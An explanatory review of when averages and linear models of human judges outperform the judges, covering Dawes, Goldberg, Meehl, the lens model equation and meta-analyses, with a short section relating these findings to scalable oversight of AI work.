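# When models and averages of human judgments beat the judges who supplied them

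## What it means for an aggregate to beat its judges

An aggregate judgment is a single estimate that a fixed rule produces from many human judgments. The rule may average several people's estimates, apply a formula fitted to one person's past decisions, or add up the answers to a set of smaller questions. Psychologists have compared such aggregates with the people who supplied the judgments since the mid-twentieth century, at first mostly in clinical diagnosis and student selection, and have often found the aggregate more accurate. AI safety researchers now face a version of the same problem, because people have to assess AI work that no single person can judge reliably.

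A simple example comes from the psychology department of the University of Oregon, where an admissions committee rated applicants to the graduate programme in the 1960s. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that in the spring of 1969 the faculty rated the students admitted between 1964 and 1967, from 5 for outstanding down to 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty. Dawes also fitted a formula to the committee's ratings. It combined each applicant's Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grade average and college selectivity, with weights chosen to reproduce the committee's ratings as closely as possible. The formula used no information about how the students later performed. Its scores still tracked the later faculty ratings slightly better than the committee's ratings did, with a correlation of .25 against .19, where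 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Only 23 students had committee ratings on a comparable scale, so the result illustrates the idea but proves little by itself.

A *judge* is the person, or AI model, who supplies a judgment, and an *expert* is a judge with training or experience in the task. A *cue* is a piece of information about a case that a judge or a formula can use, such as the examination score. The *outcome* is the true value the judge is trying to predict, here the later faculty rating. A *model of the judge*, such as Dawes's formula, is a formula fitted to a judge's own judgments and used in the judge's place. The literature calls this judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method. An *outcome-fitted model* has the same form, but its weights come from cases with known outcomes. Psychologists often call such models actuarial.

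### Noise, bias and the arithmetic of averaging

A formula with no new information can improve on the committee partly because people are inconsistent. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) mentioned fatigue, headaches and boredom as causes, along with whether the applications a judge had just read were unusually strong or weak. *Noise* is random variation of this sort in judgments of the same case, whether between judges or within one judge. *Bias* is the systematic error that remains once a judge's noise has averaged out.

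A small example shows how the two combine. Four judges estimate a quantity whose true value is 50, and they answer 52, 56, 60 and 64. Their errors are 2, 6, 10 and 14, so the mean of the squared errors is (4 + 36 + 100 + 196) / 4 = 84. The average answer is 58, which is 8 too high. Around that average the answers scatter by −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the mean of those squares, the variance, is 20. The two parts add up to the whole:

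mean squared error = bias² + variance

84 = 8² + 20

This holds for any set of numbers. Each judge's error equals the error of the average plus that judge's deviation from the average. Squaring that sum and averaging over the judges eliminates the cross term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The squared error of the average (64) therefore equals the mean squared error of the judges (84) minus the variance of their judgments. The average's squared error is lower whenever the judges disagree, even if none of them has special insight.

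Averaging does not reduce the 8-point bias. If the same judges had scattered just as widely around the truth, answering 44, 48, 52 and 56, their average would have been exactly right and would have beaten all four of them. Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Suppose judges are drawn at random from a large pool with a bias of 8 and a variance of 20, and their noise is independent. The expected squared error of an average of *n* judges is then 64 + 20/*n*, which is 84 for one judge, 69 for four and 65 for twenty, and never falls below 64. *Shared error* is error that several judges have in common and that therefore survives averaging.

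The identity also applies to one person who judges the same case many times, but what counts as bias then changes. If an interviewer always marks shy applicants down, averaging that interviewer's repeat interviews would not remove the bias. If colleagues don't share the habit, the same error becomes part of the scatter between judges, and averaging everyone's ratings dilutes it, but the error remains if they all have the habit.

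Some researchers dispute whether stable differences between judges count as noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, whose book *Noise* (2021) popularized the term, define it as "unwanted variability in judgments" and include such differences. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, reply that a judge's consistent policy reflects goals, values and training, and that differences in policy are often honest differences of opinion that deserve a closer look. The objection is strongest when no outcome will ever show who was right, because averaging then treats a considered minority view the same as a slip of attention.

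Most of the older studies report correlations instead of squared errors, and a judge's correlation with the outcome is unaffected by a constant bias, such as rating every applicant ten points too high. When these studies report that a formula beat a judge, they usually mean that it ordered the cases better. Dawes defended the use of correlations by arguing that most selection problems involve picking the best few candidates from a pool, which requires only a good ranking. Correlation is less adequate when the value itself matters, as with a probability or a safety threshold.

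### Three ways of aggregating

A model of the judge pools one person's decisions across many cases. It removes that person's inconsistency but keeps their mistaken weights. It also loses any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express, so it beats the judge only if the inconsistency reduced accuracy more than the lost insight improved it. Psychologists analyse this trade-off with the lens model.

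Combining different judges' answers to the same case reduces each judge's noise and the biases that the judges do not share. In a study described by Doherty and colleagues, sixteen insurance managers judged the files of prospective agents. The cues in the files predicted the individual managers' judgments with correlations between .45 and .70, and predicted the average of the sixteen with a correlation of .74, so the average was more consistent than any single manager. These correlations measure consistency, however, not accuracy. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists the same study among those in which models of the judges did worse than the judges themselves. The models' correlation with the agents' actual success was .08 lower than the managers' own.

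*Decomposition* splits a single judgment into smaller ones, which people answer separately and a rule then combines. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and the city argued over the merits of particular bullets. In a study Dawes retells, Hammond and Adelman (1976) asked policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet for stopping effectiveness, probability of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The experts had rated the top-scoring bullet better than the standard one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. The combining rule kept people who had been arguing about ballistics and policy at once from skewing the result, but it could not have corrected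 an error shared by all the experts' ratings.

### Four things to beat

An aggregate said to "beat the judges" may have beaten the average judge, the best judge, the decision the judges would have reached as a group, or a model fitted to the outcomes. These standards can differ widely, as one dataset shows. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. The outcome was the diagnosis of each of 861 patients.

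| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Actuarial formula | .44 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | .31 |
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Least accurate clinician | .14 |

The average of the 29 clinicians beat the typical clinician but lost to the best one. A writer who reported only one of these results would be accurate but could mislead readers. In the worked example above, the average of 58 was likewise closer to the truth than the judges were on average, but two of the four judges were closer still. The model of the average scored slightly lower than the average itself, which makes sense if averaging the 29 judgments had already cancelled most of their noise and left little for the formula to remove.

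The best judge is a harder standard than it looks, because that judge can be identified only after the outcomes are known. Goldberg's patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the most accurate clinician differed from one sample to the next. An organisation choosing one clinician in advance could not have been sure of choosing the one who scored .39. For most practical decisions, an average therefore does not need to beat the best judge in hindsight, and losing to that judge is weaker evidence against averaging than it first appears.

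Goldberg's data contain no group decision to compare with the average. Doherty and colleagues report Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's view that the average of independent judgments usually outperforms the result of a group process. Discussion can make judgments less independent. Once members have heard one another, an early mistake can spread to people who would not have made it alone, and noise that an average would have cancelled becomes shared error. Discussion can also spread a correct argument, so the average does not always do better.

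An outcome-fitted model is the most demanding rival, since it draws on information that no aggregate of judgments contains.

### What Meehl and Grove compared

The field's most famous finding concerns models fitted to outcomes. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed roughly twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions of outcomes such as response to treatment or criminal relapse with actuarial predictions. According to Dawes in 1972, the actuarial method did at least as well as the clinicians in every study. Grove and Meehl later described the comparison as one between a formal method, which uses an equation, a graph or an actuarial table, and an informal one, which relies on the clinician's impression. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a 2005 appraisal of Meehl's work, concluded that his early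 verdict had "stood up extremely well".

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, is the largest test of that verdict. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, often around half, the two were about equally accurate. Formulas therefore beat experts on average, but less consistently than the usual summary implies, since clinicians often match the formula and occasionally clearly beat it. Kaufmann and Wittmann add that the result covers medical and psychological predictions and may not extend to horse races, the weather or share prices.

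This evidence does not show that a model of the expert beats the expert, because the formulas in Meehl's review and Grove's meta-analysis were mostly actuarial, with weights based on the known outcomes of earlier cases. Such a formula may beat clinicians because its makers learned something from those outcomes that the clinicians did not know. A model of the judge uses only the judge's own decisions and the cues, so it is more surprising when it beats the judge, and the improvement is usually smaller. In Goldberg's data, the actuarial formula improved on the typical clinician by .16, while the typical model of a clinician improved on the clinician by .03. Citing Meehl or Grove in support of judgmental bootstrapping therefore makes its advantage look larger than it is.

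The two claims are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Kaufmann and Wittmann carefully distinguish models built on outcomes from models built on judgments, yet in the abstract of the same paper they credit Meehl's book with demonstrating the success of "bootstrapping or replacing a human judge with a model".

For Dawes and Goldberg, the choice between fitting a model to outcomes and fitting one to a judge's judgments depended on the data available. Where a reasonable sample of outcomes exists, Dawes advised estimating the weights from it and ignoring the human judges. Goldberg agreed, and left people to find new cues and devise better ways to combine them. He proposed modelling the judge only for situations without usable outcomes. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to estimate each caller's risk but learns what happened to them only occasionally and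 unreliably.

### Why the question matters for AI oversight

*Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. The term goes back to Amodei and colleagues (2016), who wanted to make good use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues had shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the aim as letting less capable systems oversee more capable ones, for example by giving the overseer more computing power or by having strong systems debate. Many of these methods are aggregations in the sense above, because they split a hard judgment into easier ones and combine the answers. They remain largely a research programme, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated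 AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

People who supervise AI systems are often in the position of Goldberg's psychologist. Some AI work does come with outcomes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervising a system's intermediate steps has worked best in mathematics, where a step can have a verifiable answer. But open-ended work by AI agents, such as a research plan or a long report, often has no known outcome to fit a model to, only human judgments. In those cases, supervisors can't get the well-documented advantage of outcome-fitted models. They can still get the smaller gain from removing noise, but this doesn't correct mistakes that the human judges share. The Singapore Consensus lists reliable oversight when humans make systematic errors among the problems that researchers have yet to solve.

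## Replacing an expert with a linear model of that expert

Judgmental bootstrapping uses no outcomes at any stage, so whatever accuracy it adds must come from the expert's own judgments.

### Fitting the formula

The expert starts by judging a set of cases, each described by the same few cues in numerical form. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of the judgments on the cues, which finds the values of *a* and *b* in

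predicted judgment = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

that make the squared gaps between the formula and the expert as small as possible. Each X is a cue and each b is its weight. Psychologists call the set of weights the judge's policy, and the remaining gaps residuals. Suppose an admissions tutor gave an applicant 4.2 and the formula gives 3.7. The residual is 0.5, and the analyst discards it, betting that it owes more to the tutor's mood that afternoon than to anything about the applicant. For a new applicant, the analyst enters the cues and uses the formula's answer.

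Choosing the cues takes more thought than running the regression. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, recommends asking several experts what information they use, but warns that they may not know. An interviewer who thinks she is judging job skills may be responding to a candidate's height or accent. He also recommends a short list, because these regressions can seldom handle more than about five cues. Some cues need recoding before a weighted sum can use them. In hiring new PhDs, no publications is a bad sign and a few is a good one, but a very long list makes evaluators suspect poor quality. Armstrong would replace the count with two yes-or-no cues, one for having published at all and one for having published more than six papers. As a rough guide, he suggests fitting the model to at least 20 cases if the analyst invents them so that the cues vary independently, and more than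 100 if they are real.

The idea is almost fifty years older than Goldberg's paper. Henry Wallace suggested in a 1923 article that linear models could reveal "what is on the corn judge's mind". He drew on work that Hughes had published in 1917. As Armstrong recounts, Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula for the typical expert matched their ratings closely, but it correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The weights showed that the experts paid too much attention to the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts themselves were, so it is unknown whether the formula beat them. But his study does show that a model of experts keeps the mistakes they share, because the formula would also have given too much weight to length.

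### A copy of the answers, not of the thinking

A formula that reproduces an expert's answers need not resemble the expert's reasoning. Hoffman (1960) showed this with an example in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. For positive scores, X + Y always equals √(X² + Y² + 2XY), so if one expression predicts a judge's answers, the other predicts them equally well. The answers therefore give no reason to prefer either expression as an account of the judge's reasoning. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. Like the chemical formula, the regression formula can be correct without describing the underlying structure.

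Asking experts how they judge also does not settle whether they use a complex rule. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. He said he looked for an overall pattern, read certain scores in pairs and paid most attention to extreme values. Hoffman built a formula from this description, multiplying the paired scores and emphasising the extremes. Its results correlated .88 with the psychologist's judgments, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated .91. Hoffman stressed that this was a single case, but suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

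### The lens model equation

To test whether the discarded residuals help predict the outcome, researchers need cases where the outcome is known. They then fit two formulas to the same cues, one predicting the judgments and the other predicting the outcome. This is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study visual perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that the cues are likened to a lens because the judge cannot observe the outcome directly and views it through them. In an early clinical application, Hammond (1955) compared ten psychologists' estimates of 78 patients' IQs with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The psychologists based their estimates on four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between estimates and scores was .47.

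In the form that Tucker gave it in 1964, the lens model equation breaks such a correlation into parts:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- **ra** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- **Rs** is the predictability of the judge, the correlation between the judgments and the formula fitted to them.
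- **G** is the match between the two formulas, the correlation between their predictions. It is high when the judge's weights lead to much the same predictions as the best ones.
- **C** is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is positive when the judge departs upwards from the formula in cases that really do turn out better than the cues would predict.

The equation follows from splitting both the judgments and the outcomes into a fitted part and a residual. If judgments and outcomes each have a variance of 1, the fitted part of the judgments has a variance of Rs² and their residual has a variance of 1 − Rs². The outcomes split the same way, with Re in place of Rs. Regression residuals are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues, so the fitted part of the judgments is uncorrelated with the residual of the outcomes, and vice versa. The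 correlation between judgments and outcomes is therefore the sum of G·Re·Rs, which comes from the correlation between their fitted parts, and the term with C, which comes from the correlation between their residuals.

A model of the judge keeps only the fitted part of the judgments, which in effect sets Rs to 1 and eliminates the second term, so its accuracy is G·Re. G is unchanged, so badly chosen weights still reduce the model's accuracy. If the judge's policy points in the wrong direction, G is negative, and the model can do worse than the judge because it applies that policy consistently. Armstrong gives the example of journal reviewers who are biased against surprising findings, and writes that researchers with new results should hope the reviewing system is unreliable.

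### When the model wins

Goldberg subtracted the judge's accuracy from the model's to find the condition under which the model does better:

G·Re·(1 − Rs) > C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

The left side is what the judge loses by not following the policy exactly, and the right side is what the judge gains from any valid part of those departures.

If a judge has G = 0.8, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0.1, the first term of the lens model equation is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, and the second is 0.1 × √(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.043. The judge's accuracy is therefore about 0.49, while the model's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Discarding the residuals loses 0.043 of valid insight but recovers 0.56 − 0.448 = 0.112 of accuracy. To beat the model, the judge would need a C above 0.112 / 0.428, or about 0.26.

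Changing one value at a time shows how much depends on the others:

| Case (C = 0.1 throughout) | Judge | Model | C above which the judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | .49 | .56 | .26 |
| More predictable judge, Rs = 0.95 | .55 | .56 | .13 |
| Less predictable outcome, Re = 0.5 | .37 | .40 | .15 |
| Poorly matched weights, G = 0.4 | .27 | .28 | .13 |

The model's advantage is largest when the judge has a good policy but follows it erratically, and the cues predict the outcome well. If the judge already behaves almost like a formula, the model can improve little on their judgments. If the judge's weights are poorly matched to the outcome, the model predicts poorly, and even modest insight outside the policy can make the judge more accurate than the model. If a weighted sum of the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, the right side of the condition would be zero, and the model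 would beat any judge who had some accuracy but was not perfectly predictable.

### What the residuals contain

The formula can leave out systematic parts of a judge's thinking as well as noise. Although many authors call Rs "consistency", a judge who always gave identical answers to identical cases could still have an Rs below 1, if no weighted sum could express how the judge used the cues. Hoffman could separate noise from systematic judgment because his judges rated the same profiles again several days later. Two of them had estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. For one judge, the formula correlated .948 with the judgments, which is as high as the judge's own repeatability allowed. For the other, it correlated .829 and left 31% of the variance in the judgments unexplained. This judge's two sets of ratings correlated .836, which implies that about 16% of the variance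 was noise. The remaining 15%, almost half of what the formula left out, was systematic, though Hoffman's data do not show whether it made the judgments more accurate.

C measures how far the discarded part tracks the outcome. It can be positive because judges make valid use of interactions, where the meaning of one cue depends on another. A clinician might know that a high score on one scale matters only when a second scale is low. C can also be positive because judges use information missing from the formula, such as a candidate's manner in an interview. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed 259 judgment tasks and found an average C of .13 where judges worked out the cue values themselves, against .03 where the experimenters supplied them. They take the difference as a sign that the judges were relying on information missing from the researchers' formulas.

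Interactions matter less than one might expect. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and shade. The true value was the sum of the products of each pair of dimensions, so the correct rule consisted entirely of interactions. According to Dawes, the correlation with the true values was .84 for the participants' estimates, .89 for additive models of the participants and .97 for the best weighted sum. Increasing any one dimension always raised the value, whatever the other two were, and in such cases a sum closely approximates a more complicated rule. Dawes added in 1972 that errors in measuring the cues bring the best rule even closer to linear. For instance, when two tests are unreliable, a requirement to score above a threshold on both becomes something like a requirement for a high total.

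### Camerer's general argument

Bootstrapping was designed for cases where outcomes are missing, but in those cases the analyst cannot check whether the model meets the condition for beating the judge. The analyst can calculate Rs from the judgments and the cues, but Re, G and C all require outcomes. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the condition with data from many studies and with evidence about how its terms tend to be related. He concluded that a model will improve judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". If so, people can apply the method "blindly", as he put it, and still be confident of an improvement.

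The argument needs C to be small compared with the threshold that the other three quantities set. The averages that Karelaia and Hogarth report for novices and experts make it possible to check this for each group:

| Judges | G | Re | Rs | Average C | C needed to beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 | .39 |
| Experts | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 | .23 |

The last column comes from putting each row's averages into the winning condition. It is only a rough guide, since averages can hide large differences between tasks. Novices fall so far short of the threshold that Camerer's conclusion seems to hold for them. Experts, whom an organisation would most like to model, fall only a little short on average, so they probably exceed it in many individual tasks.

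The evidence also favours the model in some respects. Many of the experiments did not report C, so Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero in those cases, which they considered reasonable given how experimenters had constructed the tasks. About four-fifths of their tasks came from laboratories, where the judge usually sees only the tidy cues that the formula uses. Kaufmann and Wittmann similarly object that Camerer included laboratory tasks in a review meant to apply to real decisions. Karelaia and Hogarth also warn that G·Re only estimates a model's accuracy, and that the real test is how the model performs on cases not used to fit it.

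Camerer's word "slightly" is easier to defend than "blindly". If the judge and the formula see the same coded cues, the condition will usually hold, and when it fails, the loss will often be small. The argument is much weaker for an expert who gathers information that nobody has coded, because C could then be large and the analyst would have no way to know.

### Clinicians against their own models

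Goldberg's study of 29 clinical psychologists tests the condition on a task that seemed to favour the clinicians. Meehl, who collected the data, had chosen the diagnosis of psychosis from personality profiles because clinicians believed that it depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum would miss. C averaged .08 across all 861 patients, so the clinicians' departures from their linear models did contain some valid information. But with G at .68, Re at .46 and Rs at .77, they would have needed a C of about .13 to match those models.

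Later authors give different figures for how many models won. Dawes writes that 26 of the 29 did, while Armstrong reports 79%. Goldberg's own results depend on how many cases he used to fit the models:

| Profiles used to fit each model | Models that beat their own clinician | Average gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 861 (all) | 25 of 29 (86%) | .03 |
| 430 | 25 of 29 (86%) | .03 |
| 215 | 23 of 29 (79%) | .02 |
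| 123 | 23 of 29 (79%) | .02 |
| 86 | 21 of 29 (72%) | .02 |

Dawes's count is therefore one too high, and Armstrong's figure is correct for models fitted to 123 profiles. In every row except the first, Goldberg tested the models on profiles he had not used to fit them. The discrepancy matters little, because the differences between clinicians and their models were so small. With all the profiles, three of the four clinicians who beat their models won by a margin that rounds to zero, and the fourth by .01. The largest gain for a model was .07. Goldberg reports the 25 wins as highly significant, but his test treats the 29 comparisons as independent. All the clinicians read the same profiles, so anything unusual about those patients could have affected many of the comparisons.

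The results for the separate hospitals and clinics are less uniform. At one of them, with 200 patients, all 29 models beat their clinicians. At another, with 181 patients, the typical clinician's judgments correlated .20 with the diagnoses and the typical model's only .13. The lens model equation explains this second result, because G was just .24 there, so the clinicians' weights were a poor guide to those patients, and C was .19, more than three times what the clinicians needed to beat their models. Replacing the same clinicians, using the same test, could therefore improve accuracy at one site and reduce it at another, and nobody could have told which without the diagnoses.

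A model fitted to too few cases can also lose its advantage over the judge, because its weights pick up some of the noise that the model is supposed to remove. At the site where every model beat its judge, the share that did so fell to 97% when Goldberg fitted the models to 66 profiles, 86% with 50, and 62% with 33, which is only three profiles for each of the 11 weights.

An organisation using the method must also decide whom to model. Armstrong recommends the most successful experts, which requires a record of their success. Goldberg looked for a sign of accuracy that could be seen without knowing outcomes, but did not find a reliable one. Clinicians whose judgments were more predictable were no more accurate. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the group average were about as good as that average, while models of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse. He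 therefore suggested modelling the average or the clinician closest to it, which gives up the chance of an outstanding model to avoid a bad one.

### Predicting graduate grades

Wiggins and Kohen (1971) found a much larger gain. They asked graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois to predict the first-year grades of other students in the department from ten cues, including aptitude scores, undergraduate grades and peer ratings. Dawes reports that 80 judges assessed 90 students, and that every judge's model predicted the grades better than the judge did. On average, the judges' predictions correlated .33 with the actual grades, and the models' predictions correlated .50. Kaufmann and Wittmann list 98 judges and 110 students, but give the same average gain of .17.

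When 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon judged the Illinois students from the same cues, 40 of the 41 models were more accurate than their judges, but average accuracy rose only from .37 to .43. The Illinois judges had better policies than the Oregon judges but predicted less accurately. If C was close to zero in both groups, dividing the judges' accuracy by their models' accuracy gives a rough estimate of Rs, about .66 in Illinois and .86 in Oregon. These estimates suggest that the Illinois judges gained more from being modelled mainly because they had followed their own policies less closely.

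Dawes at first thought that linear models of judges beat the judges themselves because judges follow valid principles poorly and the model extracts those principles. In 1972 he wrote that he had been wrong. He had found that weights chosen at random, with only their signs fixed in advance, did as well on average as the weights taken from the judges.

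## How large the gain is, and when the expert wins

In dozens of tasks, psychologists have measured the gain from replacing judges with models of those judges. The gain is small on average, but in some tasks the model did far better than the judges and in others it did clearly worse.

### The average gain

Kaufmann and Wittmann gathered 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from forecasting hail to predicting which psychiatric patients would become violent. They left out studies in which judges learned how accurate they had been, because people making real decisions seldom find out. For each task, they subtracted the judges' accuracy from G·Re, the estimated accuracy of the models. They gave more weight to tasks with more judges, and the mean gain was .07 in correlation, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13.

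A gain of that size changes few individual decisions. Suppose an interviewer's ratings correlate .30 with later job performance, and both follow a bell curve. If an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher rating, it chooses the better worker about 60% of the time. Raising the correlation to .37 increases that to about 62%. The improvement could be worthwhile for an employer who makes thousands of such choices, but nobody would notice it in a single round of hiring.

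Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the models were more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, but the gains they list for each task give at most 41. To two decimal places, 35 gains are above zero, six are zero and eleven are below, so the total reaches 41 only if every zero counts as a win. The median gain is .04, well below the mean, because a few very large gains pull the mean up.

The two largest gains, .73 and .67, come from one 1978 study by Gorman, Clover and Doherty. Eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale, from interviews in one task and from paper profiles in the other. When they predicted examination scores, the gains were .01 from interviews and .29 from profiles. No task in any other study shows a gain above .24, and Kaufmann and Wittmann note that Camerer's earlier review put the gain for this study at only .08. Dropping the two attitude tasks would lower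 the overall mean only from .07 to .06, because so few judges took part, but it would lower the mean for psychology, the highest of any field, from .14 to about .04. Kaufmann and Wittmann cite the success of the models in psychology as a reason to use them more widely there, but that success depends mostly on these eight students.

The gain was larger for novices than for experts, averaging .12 for novices (interval .03 to .20) and .03 for experts (interval −.07 to .10, which includes zero). The figure for experts may be slightly too high, since Kaufmann and Wittmann's averages for experts in each field imply about .02 overall. Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar difference, .11 for novices and .01 for experts. The two reviews share many studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. But neither gives an organisation much reason to expect a large improvement from modelling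 its experts.

### A corrected estimate three times as large

Kaufmann and Wittmann ran a second analysis that corrected for measurement error. A supervisor's rating, for example, is an imperfect measure of how well someone works, so even a perfect forecast of the work would not correlate perfectly with the rating. Such errors lower the correlations for both judges and models. For the 44 tasks with enough information to make the correction, the estimated gain rose to .23. The pattern for experts and novices reversed, with experts now gaining .22 and novices .17. Kaufmann and Wittmann conclude that earlier reviews may have underestimated the method.

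The correction did not cause the reversal. Before it was applied, the second analysis already gave .13 for experts and .02 for novices. The smaller sample does not explain the change either, because the listed gains for the remaining expert tasks average only about .02.

The more likely cause is the order of the arithmetic. In the first analysis, Kaufmann and Wittmann calculated a gain for each task and then averaged the gains. In the second, they started from averages of G, Re and the judges' accuracy across tasks, and calculated the gain from those. The two procedures can give different answers. If one task has G = .9 and Re = .3, and another has G = .3 and Re = .9, a model's accuracy is .27 in both. But G and Re each average .6, and multiplying those averages gives .36. The corrected results seem to have the same problem, because the overall gain of .23 is higher than both the gain for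 experts and the gain for novices, which could not happen if it were an average of the two.

Correcting for measurement error is reasonable in principle, and the true gain may well be above .07. But .23 is not the typical gain from replacing a judge with a formula, and the reversal is poor evidence that experts benefit more than novices. Only one study in the collection, on weather forecasting, compared experts and novices on the same tasks, and its models did no better than either group.

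### Conditions that favour the model

Karelaia and Hogarth looked for features of the task and the judge that went with larger gains. Their averages for different kinds of task vary considerably:

| Feature | Average gain in correlation |
|---|---|
| Cue values | .10 when supplied, .05 when judges inferred them |
| Redundancy between cues | .11 with none, .09 with some, .04 with a high level |
| Judges' expertise | .11 for novices, .05 with some training, .01 for experts |
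| Setting | .10 in the laboratory, .06 in the field |

They also ran regressions on 150 of the tasks to separate these influences. The gain was larger when the outcome was more predictable from the cues, when judges were less consistent, when the experimenter supplied the cue values, when the cues overlapped little, and when the judges had little expertise. It was also larger when judges had no chance to learn during the study, but only after statistical adjustment. The raw average gain was .10 with a chance to learn and .07 without.

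Of the two conditions that come directly from the lens model, the judge's consistency (Rs) mattered more. In the regression, a .10 decrease in Rs went with an extra gain of about .06, while a .10 increase in Re went with only about .01. These figures are partly arithmetic, since Rs and Re help determine the gain.

Removing a judge's inconsistency does little good when the cues are redundant. If two cues carry much the same information, as school grades and aptitude scores often do, a judge who relies on grades one day and scores the next will still rank most applicants similarly. Karelaia and Hogarth offer a similar explanation, that overlapping cues can stand in for one another. They also suggest that working out the cue values may be a large part of a judge's skill, a part that goes unused when an experimenter supplies the values.

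These conditions tend to occur together. In a typical laboratory task, students combine two or three unrelated numbers. All the field studies had more than three cues, with some redundancy among them. An organisation that wants to model an experienced professional will usually have overlapping cues that the professional has to interpret, so most of the conditions point to a smaller gain.

### Direct comparisons

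Both meta-analyses estimate the models' accuracy from lens model statistics, although a real test requires new cases. Armstrong reviewed eleven published studies that compared experts' predictions with those of their models. The models were more accurate in eight and less accurate in one, and he counted the other two as ties. He rated six of the eight gains as large.

In five of the eleven studies, the researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to fit them. In one of these, the Illinois study of graduate grades, most of the models beat both the best of the 98 judges and the judges' combined forecasts, but nobody checked whether they would do so for another year's students. In five other studies the researchers clearly kept separate cases for testing, and Armstrong rated the results as four wins for the models and one tie. Some of those tests were very small. One of the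 "large" gains comes from Dawes's admissions work, where the test covered 19 students. Another comes from a study of three interviewers who rated job applicants from taped interviews. Their models did much better than two of them and tied with the third, but the interviewers' predictions correlated only about .06 with later job performance, so the models had very little to beat.

Ashton, Ashton and Davis (1994) asked 13 managers to forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year, using figures for one or more quarters. Models of the managers reduced the average error by 6.4%, and the models' largest errors were 20% smaller than the managers'. The models were again tested on the same cases used to fit them.

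Reviewers do not always agree on whether the model beat the experts. Armstrong counts the study of insurance managers as a tie and describes small gains over the individual managers, while Kaufmann and Wittmann list it as a loss. With so few studies, changing one verdict noticeably changes the tally.

### Temperatures in distant cities

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Improving out-of-population prediction*. They recruited 1,440 people in the United States through an online marketplace and published their planned analyses in advance. Each participant estimated the average high temperature for every month in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half the participants worked unaided. The others could choose one of 18 large American cities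 and see its temperature curve while they estimated.

Hardy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates for a city and used the curve's values in place of the estimates. This reduced the average error by 0.75°F for unaided participants, from 16.1°F, and by 0.63°F for assisted ones, from 12.7°F. Both reductions are about 5%. The American temperature curves helped much more, but mostly where the task was easier:

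| City to be estimated | Error when unaided | Error with an American city's curve | Error after also smoothing the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 14.5°F | 9.7°F | 9.8°F |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9°F | 12.5°F | 11.8°F |
| In the southern hemisphere | 17.9°F | 15.9°F | 14.6°F |

Smoothing helped most in the hardest environment and had no clear effect in the easiest. The southern cities were hard because the participants knew less about them, which probably made their estimates more erratic and left more noise to remove. Average temperatures follow a regular yearly pattern in Sydney as well as in Denver, so this result need not contradict Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that models gain more when outcomes are predictable.

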